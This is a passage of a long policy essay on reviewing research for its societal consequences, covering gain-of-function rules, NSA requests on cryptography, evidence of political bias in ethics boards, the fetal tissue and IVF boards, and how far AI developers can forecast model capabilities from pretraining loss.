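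NIH then reviewed its own grants and suspended more than 40. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis grants among them. NIH's deputy director flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter to the White House. The group argued that the tuberculosis grants were for basic studies of how the bacterium works and did not belong in the dangerous category. It has an obvious interest in those grants, and NIH has not published its reasons for each suspension. Still, tuberculosis already kills more than a million people a year, and it is hard to see why half of the country's most dangerous experiments would concern it. If the group is right, these grants were wrongly flagged, like the projects in the invented example, and real patients are waiting for the results.

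The 2017 framework sent four projects to review in more than six years. Under the 2025 order, which was aimed at largely the same dangers, officials suspended or flagged more than 200 within a few months. The number rose because the wording and the incentives of the people applying it had changed, not because biology had become that much more dangerous. In the order's first days, several experts quoted in *Science*, whose comments the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarized, had warned that its language was vague and broad enough to stop fairly safe studies with large benefits. Lipsitch supported the order cautiously.

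Delarosa and colleagues proposed splitting the test in two to make it workable. Committees would first pick out projects by their expected outcomes, as before. A second review, perhaps by a separate board, would then use ethical criteria to decide whether the possible consequences were acceptable. For those criteria they turned to the National Commission's Belmont Report, which discusses the "longer-term benefits and risks" of new knowledge. But the commission gave the duty of recognizing those benefits and risks to "members of the larger society".

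### What replaced the suspended policy

The replacement policy was due in 120 days but took 441. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, supersedes the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It has two tiers. Dangerous gain-of-function research, which seeks one of the seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing it, cannot get federal money. "Potential" dangerous research, which has more than a trivial likelihood of producing one of them, may get federal money after an independent board has reviewed it. Research falls into either tier only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences".

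The policy finally defines that phrase as an event with substantially negative effects on a critical area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is a surge of patients large enough to impair the health system. The effects can include an "information hazard", or danger from the knowledge itself. Reviewers must therefore now consider both the risks of doing the research, such as an escaped virus, and the societal effects of publishing a method.

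The lead researcher would first decide whether the plan fits either definition and sign a statement saying so. If the plan might fit one, a committee of at least five experts at the university would help analyze the risks and benefits, including the societal ones. If the funder is interested, the researcher and the committee would write a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiments to keep them out of the forbidden tier. The independent board would then have 90 days, "to the extent practicable", to make a recommendation, but should finish within 30 days in an emergency or when national security requires it. The funding agency would then make the final decision.

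Ninety days is a reasonable wait for a grant that will run for five years. But the policy also creates work that the invented example left out, because someone has to determine which projects are on the list. Institutions with federal life-science funding must check all their life-science research against the definitions, including work funded by others. The board may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is not covered. A careful university will flag too much, because a researcher who fails to recognize dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years, while flagging a harmless project only takes some time.

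Officials describe the policy as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Under the old lists, scientists knew which research was covered, but the lists went out of date. A test based on risk can catch a pathogen that nobody has seen before, but two universities may apply it differently, which was one of the original objections to judging societal effects at all. AI developers face a similar choice when they set capability thresholds. Even Lipsitch, who wanted stricter rules, thought that in practice the policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology was more hostile. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*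 that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research.

The ban leaves out two large areas of research. Companies that take no federal money need not follow the policy, though the government encourages them to and has a working group looking at private research. Bills introduced in both houses of Congress in March 2025 would create an independent board to approve federal funding of high-risk research, but they would not cover privately funded research either. Purely computational work is also exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that an interagency group will instead monitor how AI and biology come together. The policy applies if a team designs a dangerous organism on a computer and proposes to make it, but generally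 not if the team stops at the design, even though a design is much easier to copy than a virus.

By early December 2026 the new board had not reported a single review. The policy gave agencies until October (90 days) to set up the board and until November (120 days) to issue guidance, though elsewhere it allows 180 days for the guidance. On its page of reviews, ASPR said only that a federally funded research center would run the board and that details would follow. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a July notice, said that flagged projects would stay paused until the guidance and the board were both in place, so some have probably been waiting since the middle of 2025.

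This repeats the mistake of 2014. When the law requires approval and nobody can give it, the requirement amounts to a ban, as embryo researchers found after a federal ethics board lapsed in 1980. A funder that wants a short list could easily avoid the problem by appointing the reviewers before the rule takes effect and letting a project go ahead if they miss their deadline. Letting projects go ahead by default is risky for the most dangerous work, where a missed deadline should probably not count as approval. An automatic appeal to a named official would at least make someone responsible for ending the delay in those cases.

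### Cryptography

Cryptography, the science of codes, is a useful comparison because its danger lies entirely in knowledge. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had the field largely to itself. University researchers then began to publish strong new methods of encryption. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing such work might violate export law. The following year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but lifted the order after protests.

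The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group of academics and agency staff recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many researchers took part anyway, and the field flourished. There was no pause, so the system caused little delay, but it could not stop a paper that somebody was determined to release. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. A copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

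Nobody outside the government has been able to measure the harm that the NSA feared, because the agency could hardly publish a list of the codes it could no longer break. Unlike a biosafety committee, which can point to an infection, reviewers who rely on secret information may be right and still have no way to show it.

The dispute returned in December 2026 over discoveries made with AI. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026). The companies had themselves told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, announced no pause. It said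 that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop people from using their models to develop new attacks.

So far this resembles the arrangement of 1981 more than the funding ban of 2025, because the agency made a request and the companies decided what to do. But in 1981 the agency wanted to see papers before publication, while in 2026 it reportedly wanted the research to stop.

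Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, replied in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This argument is stronger in cryptography than in virology, because a flaw in a widely used encryption method exists whether or not American scientists look for it, whereas a more transmissible virus may well never exist if they don't make it. If they stop looking, a foreign intelligence service may find the flaw first, while banks and hospitals unknowingly keep relying on the flawed encryption.

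Publishing the flaw on the day of its discovery would be just as foolish, since attackers could exploit it before every bank had replaced its software. Security researchers usually tell the people who can fix a flaw and set a date for publication. This is a kind of mandatory delay, but it applies to the announcement rather than the research. It seems a better model than prior approval for dangers that already exist and that someone can repair. The case for stopping work before it starts is strongest where the research would create the danger, as with an enhanced virus, and where no repair could come in time.

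## Did approvals become political or stall?

Defenders of the exclusion clause fear that reviewers allowed to judge the consequences of research will approve whatever suits their politics, or that they will never finish their reviews. These problems can occur separately, since a committee that agrees on its politics can reject many proposals in a day, and one with no political views can delay a questionnaire for months. American research has produced a case close to each extreme, and psychologists have also tested directly for political bias.

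### Matched proposals

In 1985 the psychologists Stephen Ceci, Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin published what is still the best test of whether IRBs judge research by its politics. They invented proposals for studies of discrimination in hiring and sent them to 157 university boards. Some of the studies would look for discrimination against short or overweight people, a topic the psychologists expected to upset nobody. Others would look for discrimination against women and minorities, or for "reverse discrimination" against white men. The psychologists also varied the ethics of the procedure, so that only in some versions would the researchers deceive their subjects or fail to explain the study to them afterward.

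The boards were about twice as likely to reject the politically sensitive proposals, even though these treated their subjects no worse. Boards usually cited an ethical problem such as deception when they rejected a study of height or weight, but they most often cited the political impact of the possible findings when they rejected a sensitive study. One board wrote that the findings could set affirmative action back twenty years.

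The exclusion clause had been in force since 1981. It formally applied only to research funded by the health department, but many universities used the same standards for all research. A board that rejected a study because of its effect on affirmative action, and gave that reason in writing, was therefore doing almost exactly what the clause prohibited. The clause did not keep political judgments out of these decisions.

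In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), including Ceci, describe the same experiment with a different emphasis. They report that boards were more likely to reject a study of discrimination against white men than an otherwise identical study of discrimination against women and minorities. They add that boards defended these decisions by citing respectable concerns, such as a small sample, but applied those concerns inconsistently. A researcher who received a rejection letter could not have known that anything was wrong, because the double standard appeared only when someone compared the letters.

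Part of the gap could reflect a reasonable concern about a conduct risk, harm to the people under study. An employer caught turning away Black applicants has more to lose than one caught turning away short applicants. But this concern doesn't explain why boards would be harder on a study of discrimination against white men than on one of discrimination against women, and it isn't the reason boards most often gave in writing.

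The experiment is more than forty years old and concerned a single political issue, so it is weak evidence of how boards today would treat a study of immigration or policing, for example. Honeycutt and Weiss, severe critics of review boards, call it "tentative evidence". Nobody appears to have published a full replication with real boards. Lemmon and Smith (2026), in *Perceived Risk and Review Decisions for Politically Sensitive Research Protocols*, describe a planned study that would come close to one. Participants will judge matched proposals for educational research that differ only in how sensitive the topic is, and the researchers will also submit the same proposals to boards in Texas. They expect the sensitive versions to do worse, but had no results as of May 2026.

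Some of the variation that Ceci and colleagues found had no obvious connection to the topic. *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards*, by Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus, Ceci and colleagues, reports that one university would often approve a proposal without changes while another in the same city amended or rejected the identical text. It also cites a 1991 survey in which psychologists weighed the costs and benefits of hypothetical studies. Those who stressed the costs were more often women with recent doctorates in fields such as counseling who worked in jobs serving clients. Those who stressed the benefits were more often men with older doctorates in basic psychology who worked in research. A board's decisions could therefore change with its membership even if no member was thinking about party politics.

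### How standards drift

Reviewers can also become stricter without being hostile to a topic. In 2018 the psychologist David Levari and colleagues asked ordinary people to act as a review board, approving or rejecting research proposals one at a time. Some proposals were clearly acceptable, some clearly unethical and some ambiguous. When the researchers gradually made unethical proposals rarer for one group, people in that group began to reject ambiguous proposals that they would have approved earlier.

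The same thing happened with much simpler judgments. Participants had to pick out blue dots from a series that ran from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, participants started to call purple dots blue. The effect persisted even when they were warned about it or paid to be consistent.

If real boards behave this way, a steady rate of refusals is poor evidence that researchers keep proposing bad studies. The effect would be a particular problem for reviewers whose job is to catch rare disasters. After a few years of harmless proposals, they might begin to see danger in work that their predecessors would have approved quickly, while believing that they were applying the same standard.

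But the participants were not trained reviewers, as Honeycutt and Weiss acknowledge, and they had no colleagues to argue with. Stark (2007), a sociologist who sat in on board meetings, found in *Victims in Our Own Minds* that real boards develop "local precedents", or rules of thumb from earlier cases. These keep a board's decisions consistent over time, though other boards may decide differently. A precedent could stop a standard from drifting or preserve a mistake for years. To find out which is more common, someone would have to show a board its own old cases, with the decisions removed, and see whether it decided them the same way.

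### The Jane Doe dispute

Critics of review boards often cite Elizabeth Loftus and Melvin Guyer. In the 1990s psychologists fought bitterly over whether people could repress memories of childhood abuse and recover them years later. The psychiatrist David Corwin had what looked like excellent evidence that they could. He had videotaped a six-year-old girl, known as Jane Doe, who said that her mother had abused her. Eleven years later he taped her again. At first she could not remember any abuse, but then she recalled an incident in the bathtub. The Seattle Times' *Professor questions study, then others question her* (2003) reports that she allowed the second tape to be shown for educational purposes, and that some clinicians wept when they saw the tapes at conferences.

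Loftus, a psychologist then at the University of Washington, thought Corwin had offered little evidence that the abuse had happened. She and Guyer, of the University of Michigan, searched public records and interviewed people who had known the family. *Who Abused Jane Doe* (Loftus and Guyer, 2002) used the case to argue that single case histories can badly mislead.

By then they had spent about three years under investigation. Jane Doe had complained to the University of Washington that Loftus was invading her privacy, and the university took Loftus's files. At Michigan, the chair of the review board wrote a confidential memo that opponents used against both researchers. Both universities eventually cleared the researchers. Honeycutt and Weiss present all this as retaliation for an unwelcome inquiry, and it may well have been.

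Jane Doe had a serious complaint, though. She had agreed to let Corwin show a tape, but not to let strangers look into her childhood. She later gave up her anonymity, and APSAC's *Jane Doe Case Report Articles* lists an essay under her own name, Nicole Kluemper, about "Having Her Confidentiality Violated". She also sued, and in 2007 the California Supreme Court dismissed most of her claims but let her pursue the claim that Loftus had misrepresented herself to get an interview with Kluemper's former foster mother. Loftus denied it, and the parties settled.

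The research could have harmed a living, identifiable woman whose past it examined. That is a conduct risk, and a board that followed the exclusion clause to the letter could still have worried about it. To show that politics drove the universities' investigations, we would need to know how they would have treated two researchers who searched the same records to confirm the abuse, and nobody can know that. Loftus told The Seattle Times that a case history is "half of the story and one person's opinion", and the same caution applies to accounts of review boards.

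### Which way the politics runs

*Toward a Natural History of Ethical Censorship* (Katz, 2007) collects many such stories. Two of them come unusually close to a controlled comparison. The board at Brigham Young University, a school owned by the Mormon church, blocked an anonymous questionnaire about what gay Mormons thought of their church. Another researcher took the same design to Idaho State University, where the board saw no problem with it.

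The other cases vary in their political direction. A board in the California State University system reportedly blocked an admissions study that might have shown that affirmative action continued after the state banned it. A board at another university on the East Coast stopped a study much like the sociologist Devah Pager's work on employers who discriminate against Black applicants and people with criminal records. Separately, a political appointee in a Republican administration had canceled Pager's own grant on the grounds that the government should not pay for deception. Officials restored the grant after the appointee left.

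Kaufmann argues in *Reforming University Ethics Boards* that ethics committees in the social sciences lean left because most academics in those fields do. The experiment with the hiring proposals supports that view for one issue in the 1980s. But Katz's cases better fit the idea that boards follow local opinion, whatever it is, and the university's interests. If so, a rule against political judgments has to work against the prevailing opinion and interests at each institution, and the people best placed to notice a violation will often share the assumption behind it.

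Boards in Katz's cases also protected businesses. At the University of California, San Francisco, the health researcher Ruth Malone worked with local residents who wanted to find out which shops in a poor neighborhood illegally sold single cigarettes. Prosecutors had promised in writing not to charge anyone. The board still refused to approve the study, because it held that researchers should not give clerks an opportunity to break the law. At the same campus, William Woods planned to inspect bathhouses to see whether they followed public health rules. The board required him to explain the study to the managers first and ask for their consent, which would have ruined the study.

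Katz thinks the boards were shielding third parties from embarrassing findings. That may be true, but the boards justified both refusals by citing consent or the law, not public policy. The exclusion clause cannot stop a board from acting on a political motive that it presents as a concern about participants. Clark and colleagues argue that detecting such a motive requires comparing similar proposals, but boards rarely publish the decisions outsiders would need for that comparison.

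### The fetal tissue board of 2020

University boards draw most of their members from the faculty, so their political leanings are at least partly accidental. Politicians can also choose the reviewers. In 2019 the Trump administration announced that university researchers seeking new NIH grants to work with tissue from aborted fetuses would have to go before an ethics advisory board. Scientists use this tissue, for example, to give mice a human-like immune system for testing HIV drugs.

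HHS appointed 15 people to the board. The chair, Paige Comstock Cunningham, had once led the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life, and by press counts about ten members had publicly opposed abortion or research with fetal tissue. On July 31, 2020, the board considered 14 proposals that NIH's scientific reviewers had judged worth funding. It advised the health secretary to withhold funding from 13. The exception was a proposal to help test an alternative to fetal tissue, using tissue the researchers already had. Dissenting members complained that the department had packed the board with people who had already publicly opposed such research.

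The board was very quick. It dealt with all 14 proposals at one meeting and reported in August. Judged only by speed, the review system was a success.

Congress had created this kind of board to protect research. From 1988 to 1993 HHS refused to fund experiments that transplanted fetal tissue into patients, even after an expert panel had advised that the work was acceptable. In 1993 Congress therefore barred the health secretary from withholding money on ethical grounds from a project that had passed scientific review, unless an ethics advisory board recommended withholding it. The law let the secretary choose the board's 14 to 20 members. They had to include a lawyer, an ethicist, a practicing physician and a theologian, and between a third and half had to be scientists. A theologian and a physician can both oppose abortion, so members from different professions may still share the same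 views.

This episode is better evidence that decisions depend on who is appointed. In April 2021, after the Biden administration took over, HHS dropped the requirement and said it would not convene another board, although the proposals were no more ethical than before. The episode does not show that reviewers misjudge the societal effects of research, because the argument over fetal tissue has little to do with what people might later do with a new HIV drug. It is mainly about where the tissue comes from, whether the women who donated it had properly consented, and whether scientists could use something else.

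### Thirteen years without a reviewer

The opposite happened with in vitro fertilization, in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body. In 1975 the federal health department adopted a rule that it would not fund research on the technique until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the application, but it had no such board at the time. In 1977 Pierre Soupart, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, applied for a grant to study whether fertilization in the laboratory damaged an embryo's chromosomes. NIH's scientific reviewers approved the project, which then had to wait for the department to appoint the board.

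The board began meeting in 1978, the year the first baby conceived this way was born in England. It held public hearings around the country and considered the status of the embryo, the risk to children and wider effects on society. In May 1979 it reported that the research could be ethically acceptable on certain conditions, including that scientists would not keep embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

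The national board took about a year to reach a qualified yes on one of the most divisive subjects in American medicine, one linked to the abortion debate. But the health secretary neither accepted nor rejected its advice. The department let the board's charter and funding run out in 1980, while the rule requiring the board's review remained. Soupart died in 1981 without a decision. HHS published a draft charter for a new board in 1988 but never appointed one, and the deadlock lasted until Congress removed the requirement in June 1993.

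In the 1980s, successive secretaries left the board's seats empty, which had the effect of a ban without any official having to announce, sign or defend one. Politics probably had a lot to do with it, since any secretary who revived the board would have angered opponents of abortion. Politics also shaped the appointments in 2020, but that time the secretary filled the board with opponents.

The rule covered only federal money, so private clinics went ahead. The first American baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born in December 1981, and clinics treated growing numbers of patients while NIH could not pay for studies of the treatment's safety or effectiveness. The rule was supposed to ensure careful ethical thought about the technique, but it helped to separate the technique's use from research that might have improved it.

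Ending the deadlock did not lead to much federally funded research either. An NIH panel proposed funding some embryo research in 1994, but President Clinton refused to fund the creation of embryos for research, and since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys them. A working board might not have changed the final outcome, but it would have forced someone to decide sooner. Under the later ban, researchers knew what the government would not fund and who had made that decision. The gain-of-function pause of 2014 also stopped work before officials had settled who would review it, although that wait lasted years rather than more than a decade.

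The 1993 law avoided one of the mistakes of the 1975 rule, which had allowed inaction to stop research. Under the new law, research that had passed scientific review could go ahead unless an ethics advisory board recommended otherwise, and the board had 180 days to report. A secretary who wanted to stop the research had to appoint a board and get a recommendation in public. The fetal tissue board shows that a determined secretary can do that, but it took an identifiable decision, which the next administration could reverse.

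### What ordinary review does without judging consequences

It is hard to blame delays on reviewers who argue about society's future, because other reviewers aren't fast either. Ordinary IRBs, which have been instructed since 1981 to ignore such questions, provide a rough baseline. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarizes the main surveys up to 2003, three of which counted what happened to proposals.

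| Proposals | Approved as submitted | Changed, queried or approved with comments | Deferred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 institutions, 1974–75 | 44% | 50% | not given | not given |
| New studies at one teaching hospital over a year, published 1984 | 28% | 64% | 8% | none |
| Political science research, 1987 survey | 88% | 12% | not given | none |

The first survey, which the National Commission paid for, lacked data on the remaining 6 percent of projects. The third relied on reports from department chairs, and fewer than half responded.

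Boards seem to reject few proposals outright. The AAUP cites a later study for NIH that also found few rejections, but in which boards approved fewer than 20 percent of proposals as submitted. Boards mostly use their power to ask for changes, and they seem to have grown more demanding. In a 1969 survey of 300 biomedical boards, 34 percent had never modified or rejected a project. The surveys covered different institutions and counted different things, so the trend is uncertain, but much of the apparent increase in demands happened while the exclusion clause was in force.

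The political science figures are the most surprising, because political scientists study the subjects where a partisan board might be expected to interfere. Department chairs reported 159 proposals cleared without change, 22 cleared after changes and none denied. Only three of 29 departments reported significant problems. These figures are consistent with the experiment with the hiring proposals, whose designers chose topics likely to draw objections. Most political science is much less contentious, and researchers tend to avoid proposals they expect to fail.

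How long researchers wait is harder to establish. In the winter of 2002–03, staff of a National Academies panel looked at the websites of 47 large research universities. Only 20 estimated how much time to allow. Of those, 15 advised at least four weeks, longer than the three weeks the Mudd Code suggests, and four advised more than six. These were the universities' own estimates of the minimum, and reviews could take much longer. Honeycutt and Weiss mention a board that took almost a year to review a project that used public records.

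The causes of such delays are often mundane. *The case against ethics review in the social sciences* (Schrag, 2011) describes a researcher in Britain who wanted to observe how people learned skills at a computer games company. Her ethics committee at first demanded written consent from all of the roughly 250 workers, every delivery person and any barista who served coffee while she chatted with them. Psychologists in New Mexico describe a longer struggle, over surveys that asked students about trauma and sex, in the Association for Psychological Science's *‘Sensitive’-Topics Research*. When they showed their board evidence that such surveys were low in risk, the board replied that their own students might be unusually vulnerable. They eventually tested this in an experiment, in which students found the surveys less upsetting than ordinary life stresses.

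Both boards were worried about participants, so telling them to ignore societal effects would not have saved time. In at least one of Schrag's examples, considering those effects might have helped the researcher. The anthropologist Scott Atran wanted to interview failed suicide bombers to learn what leads people to terrorism. A board objected that prisoners could not consent freely and that the interviews might expose other terrorists to arrest. Atran wished the board had given more weight to preventing bombings.

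A slow review isn't necessarily a careful one, either. In the 1974–75 survey, boards often changed consent forms, but the new versions were on average no easier to read than the originals. In a study published in 1982, researchers sent 32 boards three proposals, each deliberately written with serious ethical problems and a faulty design. Of the 22 boards that took part, a substantial number approved them. In *Regulating Creativity* (2007), Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues, several of whom had served on boards at Northwestern University, recalled cases in which members noticed risks that the investigators had missed. But they knew of no credible assessment of whether review protects people overall.

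### The boards nobody writes about

Nearly all the evidence about political or obstructive boards comes from people who had a bad experience. Stark points out that a bureaucracy at its best runs smoothly and so attracts little notice. A researcher whose study is approved in two weeks does not write an article about it, so the published stories would look much the same whether one board in ten behaved badly or one in a thousand. Large surveys don't solve the problem, because most question individual members and so miss the differences between boards.

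Stark saw more of the boards' quiet work than most critics have. At one meeting, a psychologist on the board persuaded colleagues to stretch a rule so that an investigator could recruit the people she needed, and the chair accepted that the government might later reprimand the board for it. Another board recruited a statistician, who joined to "set these people straight". He spent his time there talking colleagues out of demanding changes to research designs, and came to think that he had learned something too. But Stark's sample is biased too, because she chose boards she felt comfortable with, and the ones that let her record their meetings were probably more open to criticism than most.

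The record also leaves out studies that researchers never propose, because they don't show up as refusals. Bledsoe and colleagues describe students and faculty who choose between doing innovative work and satisfying their board, and Katz suspects that many give up original fieldwork and use data that is already collected and cleared. Proposals that researchers abandon during review don't show up as refusals either. The hospital's reassuring figures include no refusals, but the board deferred 13 proposals, and the researchers dropped four of them. Katz concludes that nobody will ever know exactly how much research the boards suppress.

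These gaps bias the evidence in opposite directions. Horror stories exaggerate how often boards behave badly, while low refusal rates understate how much research boards discourage. The evidence on the two national ethics boards is less vulnerable to either problem, because their proposals, members and recommendations became public. But they are only two cases, and both were tied to abortion, which is among the most political subjects in American research. A board that reviewed a less contested subject, such as battery chemistry, would probably have faced less political conflict.

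### What the exclusion clause could have prevented

The clause has little to do with most of these failures. It did not apply to the national boards, which Congress or the health department set up to consider broader ethical questions. Their problems came from who controlled appointments and, for in vitro fertilization, from a rule that treated the lack of a reviewer as a refusal. The clause did apply to ordinary American boards, which still held up student surveys in New Mexico and a project that used public records.

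The remaining failure is political bias among members, which the clause seems best suited to prevent. The hiring experiment found this bias four years after the clause took effect. The clause's defenders can reply that the bias might have been worse without it, and the experiment can't rule that out because every board was subject to the clause. Removing the clause could encourage members to vote according to their politics more often. It could also lead them to state openly the objections they now express as doubts about the sample size. Stanford's reviewers discuss societal effects openly and supported every project in their first year, but they were advising a funder and could not refuse projects themselves.

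A better version of the 1985 experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would send matched proposals to many boards, with sensitive topics drawn from both the left and the right. Half the boards, chosen at random, would be told to disregard long-range effects, as they are now. The other half would have to discuss those effects and write down their conclusions. If fear of politics justifies the current instruction, the boards that discuss long-range effects should reject more of the sensitive proposals, disagree more with one another and take longer to decide.

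## How capability-advancing AI research differs

The case for leaving societal effects out of review assumes that reviewers can't tell what research will lead to and that someone else can deal with any harm later. Both assumptions are reasonable for a study of housing payments. For research that makes AI more capable, the first is partly wrong and the second is often wrong.

### What researchers foresaw when a conference asked them

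In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, both good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long. In around 10 percent of papers, the authors effectively opted out, for instance by writing that the question was "not applicable", which the organizers allowed for very theoretical work. On average, authors used words for "positive" somewhat more often than words for "negative".

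The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with one of the most consequential papers of the year, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. The statement listed disinformation, phishing and fraudulent academic essays among the possible misuses, and within three years many teachers were complaining about such essays. It got a good deal right, but OpenAI wrote it after training the model.

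Other authors doubted that they could predict anything. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, coded 300 of the statements. Some authors wrote that the effects were hard to discuss because they depended on how people used the method. One team called the ethical problems that might follow from applying its work an "indirect (and unpredictable) side-effect". Other authors mentioned only benefits.

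Authors had little reason to try harder, because the organizers had promised not to reject a paper solely for its impact statement. But reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed a problematic dataset. Prunkl and colleagues also compared the requirement with IRB review. NeurIPS asked about a broader set of effects than IRBs do, but only after the research was finished, whereas IRBs review research early.

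Asking earlier is not enough by itself. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which applicants for nanoscience grants had to list their projects' risks, including risks to society. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, they said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other fields.

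This is weak evidence that foresight is impossible. Neither study of the NeurIPS statements checked the predictions against what happened later, so we know that most authors wrote little, but not whether they would have guessed wrong. The statements are public and more than six years old, so a researcher could now take the most cited papers, list their known uses, and count how many the authors anticipated.

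In 2021, NeurIPS replaced its broader impact statement with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed possible negative effects. By 2025 it did not require a section titled "broader impacts", though the code of ethics in its 2026 handbook still covers research's effects on society.

A later survey suggests that researchers worry about misuse more than they act on it. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who work on language technology. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77 percent considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 percent thought about it often or always. When asked about preventing misuse, 31.8 percent said they took no steps, which was the most common answer. More than 200 others started the survey but didn't finish it, so these figures may overstate the field's interest in dual use.

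### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

AI developers can forecast one property of a model quite well before they train it. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text, across an enormous collection of documents. Developers measure its errors by the loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Loss falls fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, and OpenAI correctly forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller training runs.

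In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss (log-perplexity) of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Yang Liang (2026), writing in Chinese for DoNews, summarized the abilities that Pachocki linked to each level of loss.

| Loss on OpenAI's test set | Abilities |
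|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | effective step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| about 0.76 | solving long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | new abilities that nobody yet knows how to test |

If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 0.99 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens. A reviewer could not tell from that small difference that the second model could solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, as remarking that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.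 The last row of the table supports Yudkowsky, because Pachocki expects new abilities but cannot name them.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good answers, to teach it skills such as writing code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss does not depend on this second stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz reads the OpenAI data as showing that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Someone forecasting abilities from loss alone would have missed most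 of what OpenAI achieved in that time.

The pace is no easier to predict. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the same data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Over nine months, the old rate would have lowered loss by less than 0.02, while the new rate lowers it by about 0.12, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

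The explanation for the rapid fall matters to anyone planning reviews in 2027. Pachocki thinks many advances in pretraining could come as early as that year, with AI contributing some of the ideas. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If gw is right, the fall should soon slow down. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that measurement partly explains the shape of the curve, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

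Other trends have changed speed too. METR also measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long people take to do them. It first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, results from newer models suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months. Over two years, the first estimate implies that tasks become about 11 times longer, and the second more than 100 times. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, while the fourth showed no change in pace.

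Reviewers of a large training run can therefore expect a generally stronger model, but they can't predict exactly what it will do. However, the developer can pause partway through training to test the model, whereas an IRB reviewing a study of homicides can't test how a mayor will respond to the findings. Forecasts of the model's abilities only need to be accurate enough for the developer to decide when to test.

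### From ability to harm

Suppose a company expects its next model to be much better at finding flaws in software. This is a forecast about the model's ability. Whether criminals will use the model to break into hospitals is a second forecast, and whether hospitals will be less secure in five years is a third.

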